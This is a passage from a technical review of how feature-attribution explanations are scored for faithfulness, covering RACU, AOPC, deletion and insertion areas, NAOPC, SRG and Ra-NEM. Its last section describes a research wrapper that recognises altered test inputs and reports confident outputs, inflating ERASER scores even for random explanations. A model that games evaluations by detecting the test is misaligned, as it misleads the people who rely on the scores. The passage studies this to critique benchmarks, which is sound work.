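With RoBERTa, Integrated Gradients is the best method on SNLI and the worst on bAbI-3, where it does worse than random masking. With the BiLSTM, it does worse than random masking on SNLI. Madsen and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on both the task and the model, so no method can be recommended in general. They also note that Integrated Gradients takes about 50 times as much computation as the gradient and is rarely worth it. Attention does well on most datasets, scoring 77.7% on bAbI-3 and 36.5% on SNLI, although several earlier studies had called it unfaithful.

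The large differences are hard to attribute to chance, but the scores are not all shares of the same quantity. On SNLI, the researchers masked only one of the two sentences. With that sentence fully masked, RoBERTa's performance was still 71%, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common class, because the other sentence gives away much of the answer. Its RACU score of 56.7% is therefore a share of the fall from 91% to 71%, while on IMDB the possible fall is from 95% to 33%. The intervals on SNLI are narrow, so the smaller range did not make the score unstable, but a percentage point of RACU represents a smaller difference in performance on SNLI than on IMDB.

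### The case for one number

Madsen and colleagues want a single number mainly because it makes results easy to compare between papers. They chose an area because, unlike many other summary statistics, it doesn't depend on the step size. A team with less computing power could therefore take larger steps and still get comparable results.

This is roughly true for a fixed curve with small enough steps. But D is calculated as if performance dropped to its lowest level before any token is masked, whereas every real curve starts at the unmasked performance. In the made-up example, even a method that dropped to 50% accuracy at the first step would score only 78%. If the random curve were a straight line, a curve that never falls below the fully masked level could score at most 90% with steps of 10%, and 95% with steps of 5%.

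More seriously, step size changes the curve, because Recursive ROAR recomputes the attributions at every step. Madsen and colleagues reran the test masking one token at a time, up to ten tokens. On the diabetes records with Integrated Gradients, masking about 51 tokens at once (a tenth of the text) left RoBERTa's performance at 65%, while masking ten one at a time lowered it to 55%. On bAbI-3 with the gradient, masking about 30 tokens at once left performance at 65%, while masking ten one at a time lowered it to 30%. Smaller steps remove redundant words more effectively, and the researchers expect them to produce higher scores. Two papers that use different step sizes could therefore report different scores for the same method, model and data.

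They consider their conclusions unaffected, and the general ones do hold, such as the finding that faithfulness depends on the task and model. The ranking of methods is less stable. For the BiLSTM on IMDB, Integrated Gradients has the highest RACU of the four methods but is the worst in the one-token test, while on the three bAbI tasks it has the lowest RACU but is among the best in the one-token test. Step size may not be the only cause, since the one-token test covers only ten tokens, about 6% of an average IMDB review, and a method can be poor at the start of its ranking and good later. Either way, someone who used RACU to choose a method for finding the ten most important words in a review would have chosen the wrong one.

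### An early drop in performance

Most of the curves also show that the largest drop in performance comes within the first 10 or 20% of tokens masked, which the scores could not have shown. The pattern is clearest on the bAbI tasks with both models, and on the diabetes records with the BiLSTM. Madsen and colleagues infer that attribution methods are best at ranking the most important tokens and become noisy further down. This matters because people who read an explanation usually look at the few highlighted words, while RACU gives the top fifth of the ranking little more weight than any other fifth.

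A simpler explanation for the early drop may be that the answer depends on only a few words. Once those words are removed, performance cannot fall any further, and the remaining words have no correct order for a method to get wrong. A later study by the same first author found scores of around 90% on the diabetes records and bAbI-2, and suggested that a few words are critical in both. Noise in the lower ranks may still explain curves that level off well above the minimum.

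### Masks that reveal the label

The curves also show that performance sometimes rises as more of the text is masked. RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3, for example, increases slightly at 60% masking. This is probably because the masking itself gives clues to the answer, as with the rise in Guided Backprop's curve on Birdsnap.

The tester computes each attribution for the correct label. If the model misclassified a text and the tester used the wrong prediction instead, the attribution would highlight the misleading words, and masking them would improve performance. The score would then depend partly on the model's accuracy. But when the tester chooses words by the correct label, the choice itself contains information about that label.

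Madsen and colleagues illustrate this with the word "and", which is slightly more common in positive reviews. Suppose it appears in 60 of 100 positive reviews and 40 of 100 negative ones. A model that uses only this word can predict "positive" when it is present and "negative" when it isn't, and be right 60% of the time. Now suppose the attribution method rates "and" as important only in positive reviews, so the tester masks it only there. Any review that still contains "and" must be negative. A new model that learns this classifies those 40 reviews correctly and predicts "positive" for the other 160, of which 100 are positive. Its accuracy is now 70%, although the reviews contain fewer words.

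The next step of Recursive ROAR may fix this, because a faithful method would detect that "and" has become evidence for the negative class. But it may not rank the word high enough to be masked in every review, and masking other words can create new clues.

The positions of the masks can reveal the label too, as Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, showed for images. Suppose the task is to say whether an object is on the left or right. A good attribution highlights the object, the tester blanks it out, and a new model can read the answer from the side on which the blank lies. They express the general case using mutual information, I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If C is the class, M the mask and x′ the altered input, then

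I(x′; C) = I(C; x′ | M) + I(C; M) − I(C; M | x′).

The left side determines how well a retrained model can do. The test is meant to measure the first term on the right, which is the information about the class in the parts that remain. The second term is the information in the mask, and the third offsets the second if the mask is hard to recognise. When removed parts have a value that occurs nowhere else, such as a mask symbol in a text, a model can tell exactly where they were. The third term is then zero, and all the information in the mask counts towards the result.

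The effect can be large. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, Rong and colleagues trained a network on the masks alone, without any pixel values. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They also ranked the methods twice, removing the most important pixels first in one ranking and the least important first in the other. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 when they filled the gaps with a fixed colour. It rose to 0.61 when they used noisy averages of neighbouring pixels, which are harder to recognise.

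Leakage raises the attribution's curve and therefore lowers its RACU. Madsen and colleagues conclude that leakage can make a method look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. This holds for the comparison with random masking, which contains no information about the label. It is less reassuring when comparing two methods, because the one that leaks less can get a higher RACU without being more faithful. Madsen and colleagues saw rising curves mostly in the artificial bAbI tasks and found this somewhat encouraging for real data. But leakage can also slow a curve's fall without reversing it, in which case the curve shows no visible sign of leakage.

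The researchers noticed the problem because they had plotted the curves. They write that "the issue would have been hidden" if they had published only the scores. A reader cannot tell from a RACU of −27.9% on bAbI-3 whether Integrated Gradients ranks the words badly or its masks reveal the answers.

### Scores above 100%

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar (2024), in *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models*, avoid retraining. During fine-tuning, they mask a random share of the tokens in half of the training examples, so that the model learns to handle masked text. They can then mask the tokens that an attribution method ranks as most important, step by step, and test the same model throughout. Because the model never trains on text masked by an attribution method, it can't learn clues from which tokens are masked.

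With this procedure, Integrated Gradients scores 100.9% on bAbI-3 with RoBERTa, with a narrow interval of 97.0 to 104.9%. The earlier score was −27.9%. The model was fine-tuned differently this time, but such a large change suggests that the earlier score was due more to the test than to the attribution method. The 2024 paper suggests that leakage also caused the wide intervals in Recursive ROAR by making the curves oscillate.

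The new test exposed a problem with the normalisation. D is based on the assumption that performance is lowest when everything is masked. This is reasonable for absolute attributions but not for signed ones, which give negative scores to words that oppose the correct label. For example, if a positive review praises "great acting" but complains of a "dull plot", masking "great" and leaving "dull" can make the model predict "negative". If this happens in most reviews, accuracy falls well below the 50% it would get by guessing. In the made-up example above, a method with accuracies of 20, 15 and 25% at the three inner steps would have a RACU of 178%.

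A retrained model would not stay below chance for long, because it could learn that a leftover "dull" indicates a positive review, as with the cat's stripes in ROAR. The newer test still uses the correct label to choose the words, but someone explaining a prediction in practice would not have that label.

Because of this problem, Madsen and colleagues also report N on its own in the 2024 paper, as the area between curves, or ACU. It is the average gap between the attribution's curve and random masking, in percentage points. The choice between the two scores can reverse a comparison between datasets:

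| Method and dataset (RoBERTa) | ACU (points) | RACU (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Signed leave-one-out, BoolQ | 26.3 | 323.1 |
| Signed leave-one-out, SST2 | 51.6 | 171.3 |
| Absolute Integrated Gradients, SNLI | 8.9 | 62.3 |
| Absolute Integrated Gradients, IMDB | 18.4 | 35.4 |

Leave-one-out masks each word in turn and records how much the output changes. BoolQ contains yes-or-no questions about a passage, and SST2 contains sentences from film reviews. Leave-one-out lowers performance almost twice as much on SST2 as on BoolQ, but its RACU is almost twice as high on BoolQ. D, calculated as ACU divided by RACU, is only about 8 points on BoolQ, compared with 30 on SST2. The reversal also occurs with absolute Integrated Gradients, for which the normalisation is valid, so it does not depend on scores above 100%.

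The 2024 paper acknowledges that ACU, as a raw gap, is not comparable between models because their performance responds differently to masking. The paper therefore keeps RACU as an option for signed attributions, but no longer as a scale from 0 to 100%. As a result, no version of the score is fully suited to comparing signed attributions across models, although the score was originally introduced to make comparison easy.

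The highest score in the study, a RACU of 399.7% on a small dataset of sentence pairs called RTE, comes from beam search, which optimises the test result directly. It builds up a masking order one word at a time and keeps the ten most damaging partial orders at each stage. Madsen and colleagues regard this direct optimisation as an advantage, because a faithfulness test that takes little compute makes it possible to search for the most faithful explanation. But the search can also find masks that merely confuse the model, which would be a case of extremal Goodhart. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on these masked texts with its activity on randomly masked texts, and found no consistent sign that the texts were unusual for the model. This reduces the worry, but as they point out, such a test can never prove that the inputs are normal.

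## Deletion and insertion scores for explanations

Retraining takes a lot of compute, so researchers more often give the altered inputs to the original model, even though these inputs are unlike its training data. The usual scores for such tests are the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC) and the deletion and insertion areas. Several teams have tried to correct flaws in these scores. In 2026, one team trained an explainer to maximise the area directly.

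### Formulas and directions

Suppose an input x has N parts, and f is the model's output, usually its confidence in the answer it gave for the intact input. Let x₋ₖ be the input without its k top-ranked parts and x₊ₖ the input with only those parts. A replacement value fills the gaps. With k running from 1 to N, the three scores are

AOPC = (1/N) Σ [f(x) − f(x₋ₖ)],

deletion = (1/N) Σ f(x₋ₖ),

insertion = (1/N) Σ f(x₊ₖ).

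AOPC, which Cai and colleagues credit to a 2016 paper by Samek and colleagues, is the average drop in output, so higher is better. The deletion area is the average height of the removal curve, so lower is better. The two add up to f(x), so they rank attribution methods identically for a given model and input. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) explains that work on text calls AOPC "comprehensiveness" when the tester removes the top-ranked words first and "sufficiency" when the tester removes the lowest-ranked words first. For sufficiency, lower is better.

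Petsiuk, Das and Saenko introduced the deletion and insertion areas in 2018 together with RISE, an attribution method that hides random parts of an image and records how the output changes. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and adds the original pixels, most important first, so a larger area is better. It is equivalent to removing the least important pixels first and reading the results backwards, since an image that shows only its top 30% has lost its bottom 70%. As *Towards Symbolic XAI* (2024) points out, the two curves contain the same values in reverse order.

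Deletion tests whether the top-ranked parts are necessary for the output, and insertion tests whether they are sufficient. Suppose a classifier calls a review negative if it contains "dull" or "clumsy", and an attribution ranks "dull" first and "clumsy" last in a review with both. Inserting "dull" restores the prediction at once, which is the best possible insertion result. But in the deletion test, the prediction doesn't change until the last word is removed, which is the worst possible result.

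A developer who tunes a method may have to choose between the two scores. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the grid size of the HSIC attribution method on 1,000 ImageNet images. As the grid became finer, deletion improved from 0.097 to 0.090, but insertion worsened from 0.402 to 0.340. Some researchers combine the scores by subtracting deletion from insertion. That difference falls from 0.305 to 0.250 here, which favours the coarse grid because insertion changed more than deletion.

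### Replacement values

All three scores depend on what the tester puts in place of the removed parts. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) reports deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a ResNet-50, using over 2,000 ImageNet images and 11 replacements, including zeros, the mean colour, added noise and shuffled pixels. The ranking of the methods changed greatly with the replacement, so someone who wanted a particular method to win could look for a replacement that favours it.

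Even in a linear model, the correct ranking of pixels can depend on how the tester changes them. Suppose the output is 1 × x₁ + 3 × x₂, with pixel values x₁ = 0.9 and x₂ = 0.2. Replacing a pixel with zero lowers the output by 0.9 for the first pixel and 0.6 for the second, so a good attribution ranks the first one higher. Darkening a pixel by 0.1 instead lowers the output by 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second, so the second should rank higher. The gradient multiplied by the input ranks the first pixel higher, while the gradient alone ranks the second higher.

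Picard and colleagues prove a general version for linear models. With zeros, the gradient multiplied by the input, Integrated Gradients, RISE and occlusion all achieve the best possible deletion score. With uniform noise added to each pixel, the plain gradient and SmoothGrad do. (Their noise lies between 0 and 1, so it raises the output wherever the weight is positive, and the second ranking would strictly have to be reversed. The best order still depends on the weights alone.)

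No replacement is neutral. When Picard and colleagues filled a whole image with the replacement, the network still confidently predicted some class in most cases. Filling gaps with realistic content can also leave the evidence in the picture. If a classifier recognises huskies by the snow behind them, a program that fills in the missing background will replace snow with more snow. Picard and colleagues propose generating, for each network, a replacement image that brings the activity in its second-to-last layer to zero. This removes more information than other replacements that make the image equally strange, but we still can't tell which of the conflicting rankings was right.

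The insertion ranking changed much less between replacements. However, about 80% of the insertion score came from images unlike the network's training data, while most of the deletion score came from fairly normal images. Picard and colleagues think that insertion rewards methods that quickly make the image resemble the training data again. If so, the ranking could be stable and still be a poor measure of faithfulness.

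Deletion scores can also be misleading. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, compares removal curves for three attribution methods. The curve for Integrated Gradients falls by far the fastest at first, then levels off. The review connects this with adversarial examples, in which small changes fool a network, and notes that the other two methods avoid this problem. A steep early drop can therefore be an adversarial effect, but it still counts as evidence of faithfulness in a score based on the area under the curve.

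### Steps, range and averaging

A 224 by 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so testers usually remove many at a time. Suppose the model's output falls from 1 to 0 once the top 1% of pixels in one ranking are removed. With another ranking, it stays at 1 until 8% are removed and reaches 0 at 9%. With steps of 1% and straight lines between the points, the deletion areas are 0.005 and 0.085. With steps of 10%, both are 0.05. Coarse steps especially hide differences between good methods, because the better a method is, the more of the output's fall happens within the first step.

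Testers also choose how much of the input to remove. According to *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023), most studies remove every pixel, but some stop at 3.6, 30 or 50%. In *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested attributions for the language model Llama 3.1-8B on 350 questions about short texts, hiding 0, 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20% of the tokens. The texts averaged 169 tokens, so the test covers about the 34 top-ranked tokens. This range suits readers who look only at the highlighted words, and it avoids heavily damaged texts. But a method that ranks the top fifth correctly and the rest at random will score as well as one that ranks every token correctly.

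Their steps are also uneven, so the result depends on the averaging method. The measurement at 1% gets an eighth of the weight under the trapezoidal rule but a sixth in a plain average of the six measurements.

Finally, the tester has to combine results from many inputs. If all curves use the same removal shares, averaging the curves and then taking the area gives the same number as averaging their areas, because averaging and taking the area are both weighted sums. The average curve can still look unlike any individual image's curve. For example, if half the images lose their label at 10% removal and the other half at 90%, the average curve stays at half its starting height in between.

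The order does matter if the tester divides each score by a quantity that differs between inputs. The table shows made-up scores for two reviews, for which the lowest possible AOPC is zero and the highest is 0.25 and 0.90:

| AOPC | Review 1 | Review 2 | Divide by the highest, then average | Average, then divide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest possible | 0.25 | 0.90 | 100% | 100% |
| Method A | 0.20 | 0.30 | 57% | 43% |
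| Method B | 0.10 | 0.45 | 45% | 48% |

Method A wins if the tester divides before averaging, because both reviews then count equally. If the tester averages first, the second review dominates and Method B wins.

### Normalised AOPC

Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible AOPC varies greatly between real models. On short Yelp reviews, they tried every order of removing the words and recorded the highest and lowest scores. The highest averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 is close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second.

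They show why with two small models whose workings are known. Each takes four inputs, all equal to 1, and outputs their weighted sum, which is also 1. The weights are 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.4 in the first model and 0, 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2 in the second, and these are the correct attributions. Removing the inputs one at a time, from largest weight to smallest, lowers the first model's output by a total of 0.4, 0.7, 0.9 and then 1. The average of these drops, the AOPC, is 0.75. The second model's output drops by 0.7, 0.9, 1 and 1, for an AOPC of 0.90. Both explanations are perfect, but the second scores better because its model relies on fewer inputs.

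Interactions between inputs have a similar effect. If either of two inputs is enough for a model's prediction, as with "dull" or "clumsy", removing only one doesn't change the prediction. If the prediction requires both, removing either one changes it. In the versions that Edin and colleagues tested, the best possible AOPC was 0.60 for the first kind of model and 0.925 for the second.

Their normalised AOPC, or NAOPC, rescales each score by the limits for that model and input:

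NAOPC = (AOPC − lowest)/(highest − lowest).

Both perfect explanations then score 1. For longer texts, trying every order is impossible, so a beam search like the one Madsen and colleagues used estimates the limits. Keeping five partial orders at each stage was enough on most datasets, but AG-News, a dataset of news articles, needed 1,000.

Edin and colleagues then measured how much normalising changed the rankings, using twelve language models, eight attribution methods and five datasets. The table gives Kendall correlations between the rankings before and after normalising. A correlation of 1 means the two rankings agree on every pair, and 0.25 means they disagree on 37.5% of pairs.

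| Dataset | Ranking of models, comprehensiveness | Ranking of models, sufficiency | Ranking of methods, comprehensiveness | Ranking of methods, sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yelp | 0.87 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| SST-2 | 0.89 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| IMDB | 0.93 | 0.72 | 0.99 | 0.97 |
| SNLI | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| AG-News | 0.25 | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.83 |

Normalising barely changes the ranking of attribution methods in most cases. For a single input and model, it can't change the ranking, because it rescales every method's score in the same way. The ranking can change only when scores are averaged over inputs, as in the example with two reviews. The ranking of models changes much more. Edin and colleagues found eleven studies at leading venues that had compared AOPC across models without normalising, and they suggest that the conclusions of such studies may need another look.

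NAOPC makes the scores comparable, but it doesn't make them better measures of faithfulness. The removal order that lowers the output most sets the upper limit, even if it works by confusing the model. An explanation with a perfect NAOPC therefore has the best possible score on the removal test, but it is a perfect explanation only if that test defines faithfulness.

### Symmetric relevance gain

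Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, tried to make rankings less dependent on the replacement value. Their symmetric relevance gain (SRG) uses two removal curves, one with the least important parts removed first and one with the most important first:

SRG = area (least important first) − area (most important first).

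A higher SRG is better, and a random ranking scores about zero. If both curves use the same replacement, SRG is the insertion area minus the deletion area.

The subtraction can cancel some of the damage done by unnatural inputs. Suppose replacing half of an image lowers the output by 0.2 because the result looks strange, regardless of which half is replaced. Both curves then fall by 0.2 at that point, and the difference between them stays the same. In practice the damage depends on which pixels are replaced, since one large patch affects a network differently from the same number of scattered pixels. Blücher and colleagues had seen the ranking of six attribution methods change with the replacement, and they designed SRG to prevent this. Picard and colleagues tested SRG with more methods and replacements, and report that it does not entirely solve the problem.

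SRG also hides how much each of the two curves contributes to the score. A method with areas of 0.60 and 0.30 and one with areas of 0.75 and 0.45 both score 0.30, although the first is better at identifying relevant features and the second is better at identifying irrelevant ones.

Lan and colleagues used SRG in their language-model study to measure how much altering the text changed the model's answer. They stopped at 20% from either end of the ranking, so the middle 60% never affected their scores. Their own method, MACS, scored 0.315 and an older one, AttnLRP, scored 0.323, a difference well within the margin of error. Attention Rollout scored only 0.082 and AtMan only 0.055. But on a separate test of how well each method picked out the correct answer in the text, AtMan scored more than twice as high as Attention Rollout, with 0.315 against 0.147. This mismatch shows that neither score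 can substitute for the other. It does not show that SRG is wrong, because the second test measures agreement with an answer key.

### Training an explainer on the area

Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, use the area as a training objective. Their method, Ra-NEM, trains a second network to produce a heat map from an image classifier's internal activity. The classifier stays frozen, so Ra-NEM, unlike a wrapper around the model, can't raise its score by changing the model.

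For each training image, the second network ranks the pixels. The training program draws a random number k, keeps the top k pixels, and replaces the others with zeros, a blurred version of the image, or noise. The loss is

loss = −f(x₊ₖ),

where f is the classifier's probability for the class it originally predicted. Since every k is equally likely, minimising the average loss maximises the insertion area. Choosing the top k pixels is a yes-or-no decision with no useful gradient, so Møller and colleagues add random noise to the scores before ranking them and use a smooth cut-off when computing gradients. They know of no earlier method that optimises these curves directly, although *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* had already built both scores into a training objective in 2023.

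They trained Ra-NEM on 10,000 ImageNet images and tested it on 1,000 others, with four classifiers. Their faithfulness score is the area under the insertion curve, which starts from a blurred image, minus the area under the deletion curve, which replaces pixels with zeros. The table compares Ra-NEM with three of the eight other methods, including NEMt, an earlier explainer network that does not rank all the pixels.

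| Faithfulness score | ResNet-50 | ConvNeXt | VGG16 | ViT | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.468 | 0.395 | 0.506 | 0.494 |
| NEMt | 0.505 | 0.440 | 0.304 | 0.443 | 0.423 |
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.253 | 0.532 | 0.336 | 0.422 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.397 | 0.332 | 0.313 | 0.456 | 0.374 |

Ra-NEM has the best average score and ranks first on three classifiers, but it ranks fifth on VGG16, where RISE beats it by 0.137. Someone who used the average to choose a method for explaining VGG16 would choose the wrong one. Møller and colleagues exclude the runner-up on ResNet-50 and ViT from their claim of high statistical significance. When they repeated the ResNet-50 training five times, the scores ranged from 0.581 to 0.602, all slightly below the 0.607 in the table but above RISE's score. They suspect that Ra-NEM sometimes fails because it predicts a heat map in one pass, while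 most of the other methods work on each image directly.

They also varied the replacement value on ConvNeXt. In the first three columns below, insertion and deletion use the same replacement, and the last column repeats the scores from the main test.

| ConvNeXt | Noise | Zeros | Blur | Blur for insertion, zeros for deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
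| Integrated Gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

Ra-NEM ranks first every time, though its lead over RISE shrinks from 0.199 when the replacement is zeros to 0.063 when it is blur. The ranking, which Møller and colleagues describe as stable, holds across the first three columns, but Integrated Gradients overtakes RISE in the main test. The mix of replacements may be the reason, unless the two experiments also differed in some other way.

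### The area as a definition or as a proxy

One reading of these results follows Møller and colleagues, who assume that faithfulness, as these curves measure it, is desirable. On this view, the question is which k pixels are enough for the classifier to keep its prediction. This question has a definite answer for each k and each way of replacing the other pixels, and a method that finds better pixels is a better method. Training a method on the score is then no more suspicious than training a classifier for accuracy, as long as the results carry over to new images.

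Even then, the area is a compromise between different values of k. Møller and colleagues prove that the ranking with the largest area gives the best set of pixels at every size if each best set contains all the smaller ones, a condition they acknowledge is unrealistic for many models. Suppose the output is 0.5 for pixel a alone, 0.1 for b alone, 0.6 for a and b together, and 0.9 for b and c together. The best single pixel is a, but the best pair is b and c. No ranking gets both right, so which one scores highest depends on the weights in the average.

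On the second reading, the area is a proxy for what the classifier computes on the intact image, and training to optimize the area could make it a worse proxy. Cai and colleagues cite Wang and Wang (2024), who optimized such scores directly and obtained removal orders that changed the prediction as much as possible but no longer explained the model. The same could happen with Ra-NEM. In one example, it marks the shaft of a hammer and the outline of its head, from which Møller and colleagues infer that most of the head is unnecessary for the classification. But the cut-out on a black background also has the silhouette of a hammer, and the classifier may be responding to this new outline, which was not needed to classify the original photograph.

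The high faithfulness scores don't show which reading is correct, because both readings predict them. The same is true of robustness, which measures how much a heat map changes when someone adds slight noise to the image. Ra-NEM has the best (lowest) average, 0.152, but a method that produced the same heat map for every image would score a perfect zero.

The randomisation test, which looks more relevant, replaces the classifier's weights with random ones and checks whether the heat maps change. Ideally, the correlation between the original and new maps is near zero. Ra-NEM's average is 0.051, which Møller and colleagues take as evidence that it has not simply learned to outline objects. But that average combines 0.182 on VGG16 with −0.096 on ConvNeXt, so it is close to zero partly because opposite signs cancel. More importantly, the heat maps would change even if Ra-NEM used the classifier's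 internal activity only to find the outline of the main object, because that activity is its only source of information and random weights scramble it.

The minimal deletion set is somewhat more informative. It measures how much of the image the tester must remove, most important pixels first, before the classifier changes its answer. With Ra-NEM, this takes 16.8% of the image on ResNet-50 and 21.2% on ConvNeXt, compared with 24.2% and 43.8% with RISE. Training rewarded Ra-NEM for finding pixels that are sufficient for the classifier's answer, and this test shows that the answer also depends on them. The test still relies on the classifier's reaction to blacked-out images, which Ra-NEM's training also used throughout.

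The best evidence that Ra-NEM has learned more than a trick comes from a small experiment in the appendix, in which Møller and colleagues trained versions for ConvNeXt with only one kind of replacement each. The version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on the main test, which uses blur and zeros, almost the same as the full version's 0.468, so Ra-NEM's heat maps do not depend on the particular replacement used in training. This does not rule out the silhouette explanation, since noise around a cut-out also leaves an outline. Blur would make the outline fainter, and Ra-NEM's score does fall by 44% between zeros and blur, compared with 26% for RISE and 16% for Integrated Gradients. But blur also leaves more of the picture recognisable, which narrows the differences between methods, so the fall is consistent with either explanation.

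A more direct test would use a classifier with a known shortcut, such as the digit classifier with decoy pixels that a ROAR reviewer described, and check whether Ra-NEM highlights the decoy or outlines the object anyway. Møller and colleagues did not include such a test.

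## Raising ERASER and EVAL-X scores without better explanations

Møller and colleagues froze the classifier and optimised the explanations. In *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2024) instead kept the explanations and changed the model, which raised scores on ERASER, a benchmark for text explanations, close to their maximum. They also got high scores for uninformative explanations on EVAL-X, a test designed to detect explanations that merely encode the answer.

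### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, assembled seven text datasets in which people had marked the words or sentences that support the correct answer. A system entered in the benchmark gives an answer and an explanation, which consists of the words it supposedly relied on. The benchmark compares these words with the human markings and uses two further scores for faithfulness. Let f be the model's confidence in the label it predicted for the whole text x, and let e be the explanation. Then

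comprehensiveness = f(x) − f(x without e),

sufficiency = f(e alone) − f(x).

Higher is better for both. (DeYoung and colleagues define sufficiency with the opposite sign, so that lower is better. Hsia and colleagues reversed it.)

Suppose a model classifies the review "I like this movie. The acting is great." as positive with confidence 0.7, and the explanation consists of "like" and "acting is great". Without those words, the review reads "I this movie. The" and the model's confidence is 0.4, so comprehensiveness is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. Given only the explanation, its confidence is 0.8, so sufficiency is 0.8 − 0.7 = 0.1.

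Many attribution methods rank all the tokens instead of selecting some. For these methods, DeYoung and colleagues compute both scores with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens as the explanation and average the five results. Four of the five levels are at 20% or below, so this average mostly reflects the top of the ranking, unlike the areas under the removal curve, which cover the whole curve evenly.

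ERASER has no overall score. DeYoung and colleagues call their leaderboard a "results board" and do not privilege any one metric, which is useful because the metrics disagree. On MultiRC, a reading-comprehension dataset, attention weights matched the human markings better than LIME did (0.244 against 0.208) but scored much lower on comprehensiveness (0.036 against 0.213).

### A model that recognises the test

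A fragment like "I this movie. The" doesn't look like anything a reviewer would write. Hsia and colleagues used this to build a wrapper around an existing model. A second network, the detector, decides whether a text is whole, consists only of an explanation, or has had its explanation removed. In the last two cases, it also determines which label the explanation was for. The wrapper passes whole texts to the original model, so the predictions and explanations stay the same. It reports a confidence of 1 in the matching label when the detector recognises an explanation on its own, and 0 when the detector recognises a text without its explanation.

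In the example, comprehensiveness rises to 0.7 − 0 = 0.7 and sufficiency to 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. These add up to 1, which is the highest possible sum for any text. If c is the model's confidence on the whole text, then

comprehensiveness + sufficiency = [c − f(x without e)] + [f(e alone) − c] = f(e alone) − f(x without e).

The confidence c cancels in the sum, leaving a difference between two confidences, which cannot exceed 1. A higher c raises the maximum comprehensiveness score and lowers the maximum sufficiency score by the same amount. The sum is the insertion score minus the deletion score, measured at one removal level instead of over a whole curve.

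Hsia and colleagues used the top 10% of tokens as the explanation and trained a new detector for each combination of model and attribution method. The table shows results for Movies, a set of film reviews, and BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. The detector accuracies come from their appendix.

| Explanation and dataset | Comprehensiveness, original | Comprehensiveness, wrapped | Sum, original | Sum, wrapped | Detector accuracy |
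|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, Movies | 0.18 | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.80 | 93.3% |
| Integrated Gradients, Movies | 0.26 | 0.83 | 0.18 | 0.74 | 91.2% |
| LIME, Movies | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.37 | 0.82 | 93.7% |
| Attention, BoolQ | 0.05 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.75 | 91.8% |
| Integrated Gradients, BoolQ | 0.03 | 0.73 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 99.3% |
| LIME, BoolQ | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 99.8% |
| Random words, BoolQ | 0.01 | 0.65 | −0.05 | 0.77 | 92.2% |

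The sum, averaged over the four kinds of explanation, rose from 0.14 to 0.78 on Movies and from 0.05 to 0.88 on BoolQ. Random words with the wrapper scored 0.77 on BoolQ, while the best real method without it scored 0.16. On Movies, the wrapper also reversed the three methods' ranking by comprehensiveness.

The wrapped scores depend almost entirely on the detector. Each text occurs in three forms, and the detector recognises about 99% of the whole texts, so nearly all its mistakes are on the other two forms. If each mistake loses a full point, the sum should be about 1 − 3 × (1 − accuracy). This formula comes within 0.01 of the reported sum in all seven rows of the table. The wrapped score therefore measures how easily a network can recognise the altered texts, regardless of how good the explanation is.

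The paper's tables contain apparent copying errors. The scores for random words on Movies are identical to those on BoolQ, but a chart of the model's confidences implies that the original sum on Movies was about −0.30, not −0.05. The rows for attention and gradients on two other datasets are also identical. Correcting these errors would change some averages but not the conclusion, because LIME's sum rose by at least 0.45 on all five datasets.

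### Control of the model

Hsia and colleagues built the wrapper to show that the scores can be inflated, so it is a deliberate example of adversarial Goodhart. They do not claim that anyone has entered such a model in a benchmark or that published attribution methods cheat. They conclude that the two scores are unsuitable as benchmarks because trying to improve results on a good benchmark should produce real progress, as competition to reduce errors on ImageNet did.

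That conclusion is too broad for comparisons in which everyone explains the same model. The test scores an explanation by how the model responds, so a developer who supplies the model also controls how the explanation is measured. ERASER allows this because it compares systems that provide both predictions and explanations. If the organisers choose the model and developers submit only explanations, developers cannot add a wrapper.

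Optimising the same two scores looks much less harmful when the model is fixed. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) used beam search on an existing sentiment classifier to find the ranking of words with the best combination of comprehensiveness and sufficiency, averaged over every number of removed words. On film-review sentences, which averaged 19 words, beam search scored 0.720, against 0.649 for LIME, 0.578 for a method based on Shapley values and 0.006 for a random ranking.

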